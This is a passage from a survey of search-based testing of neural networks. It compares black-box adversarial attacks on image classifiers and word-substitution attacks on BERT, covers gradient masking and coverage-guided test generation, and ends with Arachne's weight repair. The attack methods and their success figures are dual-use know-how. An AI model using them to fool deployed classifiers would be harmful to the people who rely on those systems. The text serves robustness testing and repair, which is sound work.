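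The table compares Square Attack with other optimisers in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The last five rows come from Roith and colleagues' 2026 experiments and literature comparison. The (1+1) strategy also keeps only one candidate, but its random noise occasionally makes very large changes.

| Attack | Failures, Inception-v3 | Mean queries, Inception-v3 | Mean queries, ResNet-50 | Mean queries, VGG-16 |
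|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 73 | 31 |
| CBO with square-shaped noise | 1.2% | 227 | 96 | 40 |
| CBO on tiles | 1.5% | 417 | 250 | 140 |
| (1+1) strategy on tiles | 2.7% | 510 | 218 | 67 |
| CMA-ES, full matrix, on tiles | 0.8% | 630 | 270 | 219 |
| NES on tiles | 1.6% | 1,388 | 1,044 | 729 |

Square Attack has the lowest mean in every column. The figures come from several papers that probably used different images, and the means cover only successful attacks, so small gaps are not very informative. But the gap between Square Attack and the tiled population methods is large. The best optimisers in Zarzecki and Arabas succeeded on 90% of their ImageNet images, but with twice the perturbation budget and against a different network.

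Much of the advantage comes from the type of change. Against VGG-16, the median was one query, so in at least half of the successful attacks the random stripes were enough. Andriushchenko and colleagues also took the attack apart on ResNet-50:

| Change at each step | Start | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, separate signs | Stripes | 401 |
| Square, separate signs for each pixel | Stripes | 153 |
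| Square, one sign per colour channel | Random noise | 91 |
| Square, one sign per colour channel | Stripes | 73 |

All of these versions succeeded on every image. CMA-ES needed 270 queries, fewer than the simplest random search but almost four times as many as the finished attack.

Andriushchenko and colleagues offer an explanation for the squares. A convolutional network's first layer passes small square filters over the image, and an attack can change a filter's output most by altering every pixel under it. A 6 by 6 square changes 36 pixels and fully covers 16 positions of a 3 by 3 filter. A 3 by 12 strip also changes 36 pixels but fully covers only 10 positions, and 36 widely scattered pixels fully cover none.

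Roith and colleagues tested whether a population could use the same squares better than a single candidate. Adding square-shaped noise to consensus-based optimisation closed most of the gap with Square Attack. In a separate test of 50 attacks, they turned off the pull towards the consensus point so that each particle moved independently, and the attacks needed more queries on average. Sharing information among the particles therefore helped, but not enough to beat Square Attack's single candidate.

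### Where populations do better

One-pixel attacks provide stronger evidence for population-based search. In experiments by Roith and colleagues, differential evolution succeeded on 7.1% of images against Inception-v3, 11.1% against VGG-16 and 15.4% against AlexNet, compared with 4.3%, 4.8% and 5.9% for the (1+1) strategy.

Moving a single pixel slightly may put it on an unrelated part of the picture, so the result at one position is little help in choosing the next. A population can try many positions at once, while a single candidate may settle near a poor one. Restarting the (1+1) strategy could have a similar effect. Against Inception-v3, its successful runs averaged only 32 queries, while its failed runs used all 10,000 allowed. Restarting every few hundred queries would allow dozens of attempts within that limit.

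Query counts can be misleading when they are averaged only over successful attacks. The (1+1) strategy averaged 32 queries and differential evolution averaged 1,367, so differential evolution looks over 40 times slower, but it succeeded on images that the (1+1) strategy never solved. Counting each failure as the full 10,000 queries gives averages of 9,571 for the (1+1) strategy and 9,378 for differential evolution.

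The same problem affected the comparison between Square Attack's L2 version and SimBA, an attack that adds one pattern at a time. Against Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. On images where both attacks and a third method succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

Results can also reverse between data sets. With changes limited to low-frequency patterns and an L2 budget of 3, consensus-based optimisation succeeded on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images with an average of 173 queries. SimBA's published results are 100% success with an average of 353 queries. On ImageNet, against Inception-v3, consensus-based optimisation succeeded on 19.6% of images and NES on 68.7%. SimBA reached 86.9% when Roith and colleagues re-ran it, but with larger perturbations, which had an average L2 norm of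 4.6.

SimBA's advantage on large images may come from changing one pattern at a time. After 100 steps it has tried at most 100 patterns, whereas the population methods vary all 2,352 numbers of their ImageNet encoding from the start. When Roith and colleagues made consensus-based optimisation change one pattern at a time too, its success rate rose from 19.6% to 59.1%.

### Comparing searches over the same words

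Text attacks allow a cleaner comparison because every search algorithm can be given the same substitute words. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Searching for a Search Method*, after finding that papers often changed the substitute words and the search algorithm together, so that gains from the words could be wrongly attributed to the algorithm.

They compared population methods with greedy search and beam search. Greedy search tries every allowed substitution, keeps the best one and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps several altered texts at each step. Another greedy method needs fewer queries. It ranks the words by how much hiding each one changes the score, then replaces them in that order. The table shows attacks on BERT using Yelp reviews, with no query limit and two sources of substitute words.

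| Search | HowNet success | Mean queries | WordNet success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked words | 92.3% | 344 | 55.3% | 232 |
| Greedy, all words | 93.2% | 3,668 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 95.6% | 19,810 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.3% | 11,015 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The genetic algorithm did worse than greedy search while using more queries. The particle swarm had the highest success rate, and with WordNet it beat beam search by a wide margin. Excluding one extreme case, however, it used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search across the experiments, for an average gain of only 1.2%. Including that case raises the query ratio to 10.8.

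The swarm needs so many queries because this version tries every possible substitution for each particle before choosing one. Multiplying population size by the number of iterations therefore greatly underestimates the query count.

Yoo and colleagues also limited the number of queries, to at most 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for shorter texts. On Yelp and a set of film reviews, the ranked greedy method did best with very few queries, but ordinary greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm did worse. On SNLI, whose sentences are short, the benefit of ranking words first did not justify the queries it used. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked greedy search for long texts or limited time, and either beam search or a particle swarm otherwise.

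### When gradients are cheaper

For a neural network, computing the gradient costs about as much as computing the loss, as Zarzecki and Arabas note. Estimating the gradient from scores by changing one value at a time takes at least 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour picture. The simplest gradient attack needs only one gradient computation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ loss)

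The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original.

The signs of the changes strongly affect how much the loss rises. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the image and all n values have gradients of the same size, g. The gradient attack changes every value in the direction that raises the loss, for a total increase of nεg. If the signs are random, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the loss typically changes by only √n · εg. For CIFAR-10, the gradient attack's increase is therefore about 55 times the typical change from a random guess. Even the best of 250,000 independent guesses would achieve only about 8% of the gradient attack's increase.

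Random search avoids most of this loss because it keeps the changes that work. Under the same assumptions, testing the values one at a time would take 3,072 queries to recover the full increase. Changing whole squares can be faster when neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

Gradients are most useful when a tester needs many adversarial inputs, for example to attack every training image in each round of training. But ordinary gradient steps do not suit discrete changes, such as moving a single pixel. A tester can also combine gradients with population-based search. Dong and colleagues describe memetic computing, in which a population maintains varied candidates while gradients or another local method improve each one.

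### When gradients mislead

Pixel rounding and a saturated softmax can both hide a network's gradients without removing its errors, which is called gradient masking. A gradient attack then fails, and the network looks more robust than it is.

Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this by measuring robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. A lower figure means that the attack found more errors. They tested the first network in the table with L2 attacks, although it had been trained on L∞ attacks. The others used logit pairing or logit squeezing, defences that restrain the network's logits during training.

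| Network and budget | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on L∞ attacks, L2 of 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| MNIST, trained on L∞ attacks, L2 of 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| MNIST, logit pairing, L∞ of 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing, L∞ of 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing, L∞ of 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

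In the second row, a tester who ran PGD once would conclude that the network withstands attacks on 69.2% of images, but the true figure is at most 2.4%. Restarting a gradient attack from different points can correct such an overestimate, but the MNIST logit defences needed up to 10,000 restarts. One run of random search gave a similar result on those defences.

An attack that uses only the model's output scores can still be a poor check on robustness. On the first network with an L2 budget of 2.0, Bandits, a black-box attack that estimates gradients, reduced robust accuracy to 80.1%, while SignHunter reduced it only to 95.9%. SignHunter tries only extreme points inside the L2 budget, so it misses most of the possible perturbations. NES also approximates the gradient when its samples are close together, so the same masking can affect it. GenAttack is a more independent check because its larger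 changes still worked after the rounding that defeated an earlier gradient-estimation attack.

Even for this purpose, population-based search is not necessarily the best choice. On the attack-trained MNIST network where consensus-based optimisation did slightly better than standard PGD, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.53% for consensus-based optimisation with the same number of queries.

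Testers can run a gradient attack and a gradient-free search on the same images with the same perturbation budget, and count an image as vulnerable if either succeeds. If the gradient-free search finds clearly more errors, they should suspect gradient masking or a badly configured gradient attack. If it finds fewer, that doesn't rule out masking, since both searches may have been weak.

### Grey wolves and other metaphors

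The 2026 comparison includes a grey wolf optimiser, one of a group of nature-inspired algorithms. Researchers were already disputing how many of these algorithms are really different. Kenneth Sörensen argued in *Metaheuristics: the Metaphor Exposed* (2015) that the many methods named after animals and other natural processes were leading the field away from scientific rigour. New vocabulary can make a familiar procedure look original, and makes it harder to see what two algorithms have in common.

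Christian Camacho-Villalón, Marco Dorigo and Thomas Stützle later examined six such methods piece by piece, including the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms. They concluded that the methods reused existing ideas and that the grey wolf optimiser was a variant of particle swarm optimisation. Candidates in both algorithms move relative to the best positions found so far, although those in the grey wolf optimiser follow three leaders.

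One reply to the critics is that metaphors have been useful before. Genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and particle swarms all began with one, and the critics accept these as real contributions. Another is that a new combination of old parts may still work well. This is reasonable, but it needs a comparison with the older method and a test of which part made the difference. The grey wolf optimiser had the highest success rates on CIFAR-10 under heavy penalties, but the study didn't include a particle swarm, which it resembles, so we can't tell whether it has any advantage over the older method.

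## How do testers search for many kinds of failure at once?

The searches described so far try to get one wrong answer from one input, or to shrink the change that causes it. Before releasing a model, a tester usually wants a set of inputs that exposes many different weaknesses. Attacking 1,000 photographs can produce 1,000 errors, but if they all depend on faint pixel noise, the tester still doesn't know how the model handles dim, blurred or tilted pictures.

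To find many kinds of failure, the search must reward variety as well as errors. Some testers measure variety by recording which neurons respond to each input. Others use visible features, such as the slant of a handwritten digit or the number of bends in a road.

### DeepEvolution

*DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) uses swarm algorithms to search over image transformations instead of individual pixels. Each candidate is a short list of settings for these transformations. Five of them change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness and random noise), and four are geometric (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). The tool applies the pixel changes in sequence, then applies each geometric change separately to the result, because combining geometric changes tends to produce meaningless images. One candidate can therefore produce five test images.

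The transformations should leave the right answer unchanged. To help ensure this, Ben Braiek and Khomh set limits on each transformation by hand. They also discard any image that scores too low on structural similarity, which compares the image's brightness, contrast and structure with the original's.

The fitness function counts neurons. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that the whole test set covers. The formula is

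fitness = α × L + β × G

L is the number of neurons that the altered image covers but its original does not. G is the number of neurons that the altered image covers but no previous test has. Ben Braiek and Khomh set α to 0.1 and β to 1, so a neuron new to the whole test set counts far more than one new only relative to the original image.

Suppose a network has ten neurons. The original image activates neurons 1 to 4, and the tests so far have together covered neurons 1 to 6, which is 60% coverage.

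| Altered image | Active neurons | Label | L | G | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5, 6 | Right | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Right | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B scores highest because it raises coverage to 70%. C is the only image that exposes an error, but it scores zero. The tool saves C as a failed test, but its score does not direct the swarm to search near it.

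Ben Braiek and Khomh tried seven swarm algorithms at their default settings, with ten candidates and ten iterations, on one small network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The table gives the results from 100 starting pictures.

| Algorithm | MNIST coverage | MNIST errors | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | 50.89% | – | 53.16% | – |
| Cuckoo search | 96.12% | 3,499 | 98.30% | 3,001 |
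| Bat algorithm | 96.35% | 963 | 97.99% | 642 |
| Grey wolf | 94.55% | 2,411 | 97.83% | 1,929 |
| Whale optimisation | 95.91% | 3,601 | 97.68% | 2,335 |
| Moth-flame | 95.10% | 2,955 | 97.52% | 2,387 |
| Particle swarm | 94.04% | 2,913 | 97.49% | 2,403 |
| Multi-verse | 90.06% | 774 | 96.54% | 764 |

Every algorithm raised coverage from about half of the neurons to at least 90%, but high coverage did not reliably go with many errors. The bat algorithm had the highest coverage on MNIST and the second-fewest errors. On CIFAR-10, the number of errors rises as coverage falls from the bat algorithm down the table to the particle swarm. These differences in coverage, at most half a percentage point, are too small to show that higher coverage makes a search worse, but the results do show that testers can't use coverage to tell a productive search from an unproductive one once nearly every neuron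 is covered.

The error counts are also a poor measure of variety. Whale optimisation found an average of 36 errors per original digit, but these could be slightly different rotations that expose the same weakness. There was no random-search baseline for coverage or errors, so we can't tell how much the swarm algorithms contributed.

In another experiment, Ben Braiek and Khomh looked for damage from quantisation, in which engineers store a network's weights at lower precision so that it fits on a small device. They searched for images on which a 32-bit MNIST network and its 16-bit copy disagreed. Starting from 100 pictures, the swarms found between 66 and 136 such images, while TensorFuzz, a coverage-guided tool, found 17 with the same number of tests. However, TensorFuzz only adds random noise, so the gap may be due more to the swarms' richer set of transformations than to the swarm search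 itself.

### Several kinds of coverage at once

Covering a neuron once reveals little about how it behaves at other output levels. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) used three finer measures, all based on a neuron's normal range of outputs. The main one divides this range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs beyond either end of the range, and strong activation coverage counts only those beyond the upper end. A single image gives each neuron one output, which cannot be both inside the range and beyond it, so the measures compete.

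Li and colleagues therefore made them separate objectives for SPEA2, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps an archive of non-dominated candidates. Each candidate specifies which regions of an image to change, whether to alter their blur, brightness or contrast, and by how much. If a candidate changes the image too much, a local search can replace it with one built up by adding changes one region at a time.

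The next table compares their best version with three earlier tools. The error counts come from a separate test with 1,024 images per tool.

| Tool | Main-range coverage, LeNet-5 | Errors, LeNet-5 | Main-range coverage, VGG-16 | Errors, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting images) | 36.3% | – | 24.6% | – |
| TensorFuzz | 69.9% | 21 | 40.0% | 481 |
| DeepHunter | 71.7% | 43 | 41.1% | 507 |
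| DeepSmartFuzzer | 77.9% | 48 | 48.4% | 531 |
| Many-objective search | 83.6% | 62 | 50.0% | 547 |

The paper's headline gains, about 40% on the small LeNet networks and 12% on VGG-16, are measured against the starting images. The table shows gains of 5.7 and 1.6 percentage points over DeepSmartFuzzer, the best competing method.

Most of the improvement may come from the choice of starting images rather than from the many-objective search. In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept DeepSmartFuzzer's search and changed only how it picked its starting images, making it less likely to reuse the same ones. Main-range coverage reached 81.5% on LeNet-5 and 50.9% on VGG-16, close to the results of the full method. The many-objective version still has the advantage of optimizing all three measures in one run.

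In the table, tools with higher coverage also found more errors, which is some evidence for coverage. But the tools also change images in different ways. On LeNet-1, DeepHunter found 101 errors and the many-objective search found 87, although DeepHunter had lower coverage. Li and colleagues note that DeepHunter also shifts and rotates images and can break the limits meant to preserve their meaning, so some of its extra errors may not be real.

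### The dispute over neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that its tests activate. It is a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, which programmers measure because a bug in an untested line would go unnoticed. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every input, although different inputs activate different neurons. The 10,000 MNIST test pictures activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. An unusual input might activate the remaining neurons and produce an answer that nobody has checked.

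This is a sensible reason to look at untested neurons, but it gives little reason to trust the tested ones, because a network's error usually depends on a combination of neurons, each of which may have been active in earlier tests. Ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 combinations, but two inputs can be enough to cover all ten neurons. The threshold for counting a neuron as active is also arbitrary. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input gives 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with 0.75.

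Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage improves a test set. They added a term to two gradient attacks that evens out the activity within each layer, so that more neurons pass the threshold. With different settings, they produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two that steer a car. They then compared each set's coverage with three other properties:

| Property | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
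|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 | 33 |
| Realism of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 | 21 |

Part of this result may come from the method, since a term that evens out activity competes with the attack's main goal of causing an error. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the objective of a search, as DeepEvolution does, but they do not call coverage useless.

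A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-guided tools uncover fewer defects than gradient attacks. But retraining on inputs from gradient attacks did not fix the errors that the coverage-guided tools had found, so the two approaches may expose different weaknesses.

Another problem with the evidence for coverage is that researchers largely validated the measures on artificial adversarial inputs, as *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan et al., 2023) points out. Adding such inputs may raise coverage because they are unusual rather than because they cause errors.

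*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) separates these two explanations for language models. The researchers took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added an altered copy of each. In one version of the test, the alterations changed the model's answer, while in the other, similar alterations left it unchanged. For models such as BERT, boundary coverage rose by 19.8 percentage points with the copies that caused errors and 19.3 with the harmless ones. Averaged over all the measures and model types, the difference was about 0.3 points. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not they caused errors.

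Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 configurations it tracked how widely the inputs were distributed, and in 30 it tracked how many categories they came from. Using coverage to guide text generation increased the number of adversarial texts by a few per cent.

A newer measure, NLC, is meant to avoid arbitrary thresholds by using the variance of neurons' outputs and how those outputs vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that NLC doesn't work as a coverage measure. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still contains the original tests. NLC's developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it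 is 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

Testers can reasonably respond to low coverage by adding more varied inputs. But high coverage is poor evidence that few errors remain, and raising it is a poor goal for a search meant to find errors.

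### Feature grids and failure boundaries

Quality-diversity search defines variety by features people can interpret. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *DeepHyperion* (2021). The tester chooses a few features and divides their values into a grid of cells. The search then takes an input from a filled cell, changes it slightly, measures the new input's features and puts it in the matching cell. If that cell already holds an input, the search keeps whichever is closer to making the network fail.

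Suppose a search for misclassified 5s uses slant and stroke thickness as its features. Each number below is the lowest margin found in that cell, and a negative number means an error.

| | Thin strokes | Medium strokes | Bold strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Slanted | 0.40 | 0.62 | −0.10 |
| Strongly slanted | −0.30 | −0.05 | Empty |

A genetic algorithm that only minimised the margin would probably fill its population with thin, strongly slanted digits. The grid also keeps the bold, slanted error and shows that upright digits seem safe. An empty cell may mean that digits of that kind are impossible to draw, or that the search has not reached them yet.

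The choice of features limits what the grid can reveal. If the network tends to fail on inputs with a gap in the top stroke, and no feature measures that gap, the errors may be scattered across the grid with no visible pattern.

Riccio and Tonella's *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes DeepJanus, which looks for the boundary between success and failure. Each candidate is a pair of similar inputs, ideally one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not. The search tries to bring the two inputs closer while keeping the pair different from those it has already saved. The result is a collection of places where the system begins to fail.

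Finding the boundary helps a tester decide whether the failures matter. Almost any system fails on a sufficiently strange input, so the boundary should ideally lie among inputs that the system will never receive in use. Riccio and Tonella tested this on lane-keeping networks for a simulated car, using DeepJanus to vary the shape of the road. The boundary for a well-trained network consisted almost entirely of unrealistic roads that broke civil engineering guidelines, while the boundary for a poorly trained one included many valid roads.

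### Searching in a driving simulator

A driving simulator lets testers search for failures that develop over time. Each candidate is a scene described by settings such as the car's speed and a pedestrian's path, and testers evaluate it by running the simulation. This is much slower than classifying a picture, so testers can try far fewer candidates.

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested an industrial emergency braking system by combining the multi-objective genetic algorithm NSGA-II with decision trees. The trees divide scenes into groups by simple rules about their settings, and the genetic search then concentrates on the groups where dangerous scenes are common. This found 78% more distinct dangerous scenes than NSGA-II alone. The trees also describe the conditions that lead to failure, which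 is more useful to engineers making a repair than a long list of separate crashes.

Searching on recorded photographs takes fewer resources. It can reveal an error, such as a misplaced road edge, but not whether the error would cause an accident. Mzoughi (2025), in *Building Robust Deep Learning Models for Visual Perception Tasks*, used a genetic algorithm to choose transformations of street scenes for DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, and limited the distortion to keep the scenes visually coherent.

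### Searching a generator's latent space

A generative network turns lists of numbers into pictures, and the set of possible lists is called its latent space. Changing the numbers can alter the shape of a digit or the pose of an animal, so a search of the latent space can find failures that pixel noise would never produce. The search has no original picture to stay close to, and the tester uses the class requested from the generative network as the correct label.

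Nesmachnow and Toutouh represented each digit as a list of 100 numbers and each CIFAR-10-style picture as a list of 80. Their genetic algorithm picks the best of three random candidates as a parent, swaps a section between two parents' lists and adds random noise. They ran it 30 times for each class.

They compared the method with a local search that improves one list at a time and restarts when it gets stuck. Both methods had the same number of evaluations and used the fitness function that had produced more errors.

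| Pictures | Errors, genetic algorithm | Errors, local search | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 523,273 | 410,017 | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 classes | 2,990,348 | 2,193,465 | 36% |

(The paper gives the increases as 21.64% and 26.65%, because it divides the difference by the genetic algorithm's total instead of the local search's.)

The genetic algorithm had the higher total for every class, which is fairly good evidence that a population helps in latent space. The totals overstate the variety, though, because the misclassified digits came from only 300 runs, an average of more than 1,700 per run, and many pictures from the same run are probably similar. The errors were also unevenly spread, with 108,399 for the digit 3 and 1,698 for the digit 9. A grid of features would help show how many different weaknesses these pictures represent.

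Latent search depends on the quality of the generator. Mzoughi compared four test generators on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AdvGAN and SinVAD, the two that used generative models, exposed many weaknesses on simple images but were less able to produce convincing results on complex ones. DeepFault, which perturbs existing images, was more consistent.

### Checking that the inputs are valid

A generated input can mislead a tester if it is invalid, like a scribble that no one would recognise as a digit, or if it is valid but has the wrong label, as when a generator draws a different digit from the one requested. A similarity threshold automatically catches some invalid inputs, but it can also reject a harmless rotation and accept a small stroke that turns one digit into another. Testers can also train a model on real data and use it to automatically reject inputs that differ too much from that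 data. This may discard rare but genuine cases, which are often the ones a tester most wants to find.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2023), Riccio and Tonella evaluated such automatic checks using five generators, three classification tasks and 220 human assessors. The checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs as valid, and their results matched the human judgments 78% of the time. They were less reliable on detailed images. Valid inputs did not always keep their expected label, so labels need a separate check.

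A manual check of generated images may include too few errors to show how many of them are invalid. Ben Braiek and Khomh manually checked a sample of DeepEvolution's images, chosen for 95% confidence and a 5% margin of error, and found them all valid. Such a sample needs at most about 385 images. If one in ten generated images caused an error, the sample would include only about 38 errors, and even if all 38 images were valid, up to 8% of all the errors could still be invalid. Invalid images are also more likely to be among the errors, because the expected label may no longer fit them. Testers should therefore draw the sample from the failures themselves and ask people to label each image without telling them the expected answer. This matters even more if engineers will later retrain the model on those failures, since a wrong label would train it to make a new mistake.

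## How can a metaheuristic repair a network's weights?

To repair a network, a metaheuristic searches for new weight values instead of new inputs. A repair tool must first choose which weights to change, since even a small classifier has many thousands. It also needs a way to score changes that correct some answers and break others.

### Choosing a handful of weights

Arachne, a tool Sohn and colleagues introduced in 2019, considers only the weights that lead into the network's last layer. A change closer to the input would pass through all the later layers and probably disturb more answers. In the CIFAR-10 network they repaired, the last layer has 4,096 inputs and ten outputs, and therefore 40,960 weights.

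Arachne narrows these down with two measures. Let w be the weight from neuron i to output j, with oᵢ and oⱼ their output values, and let L be the loss on the failing inputs:

gradient = ∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂oⱼ)(∂oⱼ/∂w)

forward impact = oᵢ × w

A weight's gradient shows how quickly the loss would change if the weight changed. Its forward impact is how much it currently contributes to the output. For each failing input, Arachne keeps the top 20 weights by gradient. It then computes the forward impact of those weights and keeps only those on the Pareto front of the two measures.

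Suppose the network assigns a picture of a cat a probability of 30% for "cat" and 60% for "dog". With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at each output, before softmax, is −0.7 for "cat" (the probability minus 1) and 0.6 for "dog" (the probability itself). Neurons a and b in the previous layer output 2.0 and 0.5. The table ignores the signs of both measures.

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Forward impact | On the front? |
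|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to "cat" | 0.05 | 1.40 | 0.10 | Yes |
| a to "dog" | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.20 | Yes |
| b to "cat" | −0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | No |
| b to "dog" | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes |

The weight from b to "cat" drops out because the weight from a to "dog" has the same impact and a larger gradient.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments with five failing inputs, Arachne chose an average of four to six weights to search, about as many numbers as a one-pixel attack searches. It needs the network's gradients to choose these weights, so only the search that follows is gradient-free.

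That search is a particle swarm with 100 particles and at most 100 iterations. Each particle starts with values drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all the weights in the last layer. These values are typical of the layer, but no particle starts from the trained values. Unusually, the velocity has a minimum as well as a maximum, and the minimum is a fifth of the range of the layer's weights. If this minimum applies to every weight, the swarm cannot make small final adjustments.

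### A fitness that can prefer doing nothing

Arachne scores each candidate with this fitness, where higher is better:

fitness = (patched + 1)/(loss on failures + 1) + (intact + 1)/(loss on successes + 1)

"Patched" is the number of failing inputs that the candidate corrects, and "intact" is the number of sampled successes that it still gets right. The losses guide the search when a change improves the scores without changing any label. Adding one to each count lets the loss guide the search when the count is zero.

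Suppose two candidates, A and B, are tested on 10 failures and 200 successes. A patches 8 failures and keeps 190 successes, with a loss of 0.5 on the failures and 0.2 on the successes. B patches no failures and keeps all 200 successes, with losses of 2.0 and 0.1.

A: 9/1.5 + 191/1.2 = 6.0 + 159.2 = 165.2

B: 1/3.0 + 201/1.1 = 0.3 + 182.7 = 183.1

B scores higher although it repairs nothing. With 10 failures and 200 successes, the first term cannot exceed 11, while the second can reach 201. Even if A had kept all the successes, it would have scored only 173.5, because its loss on them is slightly higher than B's.

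The tester can correct this by sampling fewer successes or giving the failures more weight. The second row below assumes that A still keeps 95% of the successes.

| Fitness | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures, 200 successes | 165.2 | 183.1 | B |
| 10 failures, 20 successes | 22.7 | 19.4 | A |
| 10 failures, 200 successes, first term × 20 | 279.2 | 189.4 | A |

Weighting is usually the better option, since a sample of 20 successes says little about the rest of the network's behaviour.

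But A may not be the better choice. If the network gets 8,500 of 10,000 images right and A breaks 5% of them, that is 425 new errors. This may be worthwhile if A also corrects most of the 1,500 existing errors, but not if it corrects only the 8 it was tested on. The weight on each term should depend on how many regressions the tester would accept for each repair, but in Arachne it depends on how many inputs of each kind happen to be in the sample.

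Sohn and colleagues used 200 successes with one or five failures, which is more lopsided than the example. Suppose a patch corrects the only failure in the sample and lowers its loss from 2.0 to 0.5. This adds 1.0 to the fitness, but a rise in the loss on the successes from 0.10 to 0.11 subtracts 1.6. This imbalance may be one reason Arachne rarely broke a sampled success and often failed to repair anything.

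### What Arachne repaired

In most of the 2019 experiments, Sohn and colleagues used networks whose training they had stopped early, at about 85% to 87% training accuracy. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale images of clothes in ten classes, and GTSRB, which has images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

In the first test, Arachne tried to correct one randomly chosen failure, with 30 attempts for each network. It succeeded in 20% of attempts on Fashion-MNIST, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on GTSRB, and average accuracy hardly changed. When Sohn and colleagues chose weights by gradient alone, the repair rate fell to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on GTSRB. With randomly chosen weights it was zero. These results seem to support the localisation method strongly, though part of Arachne's advantage may come from having more weights to adjust. Its Pareto front usually contains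 several, while both alternatives changed only as many weights as there were failures, which was one in this test.

The next test used five examples of the CIFAR-10 network's most frequent error, which was classifying cats as dogs. Arachne reduced these errors by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on unseen test images, so the repair extended well beyond the five images in the fitness function. Its main drawback was that the network then misclassified more dogs as cats.

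Sohn and colleagues compared this with retraining the network on the same five failures and 200 successes. For each data set, the table gives the average number of the 10,000 test images for which the network's answer changed.

| | Arachne | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: cats repaired | 89.8 | 200.1 |
| CIFAR-10: all images repaired | 106.2 | 549.0 |
| CIFAR-10: dogs broken | 50.9 | 92.0 |
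| CIFAR-10: all images broken | 97.8 | 452.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST: all images repaired | 67.0 | 140.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST: all images broken | 88.8 | 122.1 |

They conclude that Arachne's patches are more focused and retraining is more disruptive. Retraining did break more images in total, including many of horses, cars and deer on CIFAR-10. But for every 100 images repaired, Arachne broke 92 on CIFAR-10 and 133 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 82 and 87 for retraining. Retraining also corrected more than twice as many cat images. Arachne is attractive if any new error takes a lot of work to investigate, but less so if overall accuracy matters most.

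Retraining was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it used only 205 pictures, a poor substitute for a full data set. But it had an advantage on the test images, because Sohn and colleagues stopped it when accuracy on those images began to drop.

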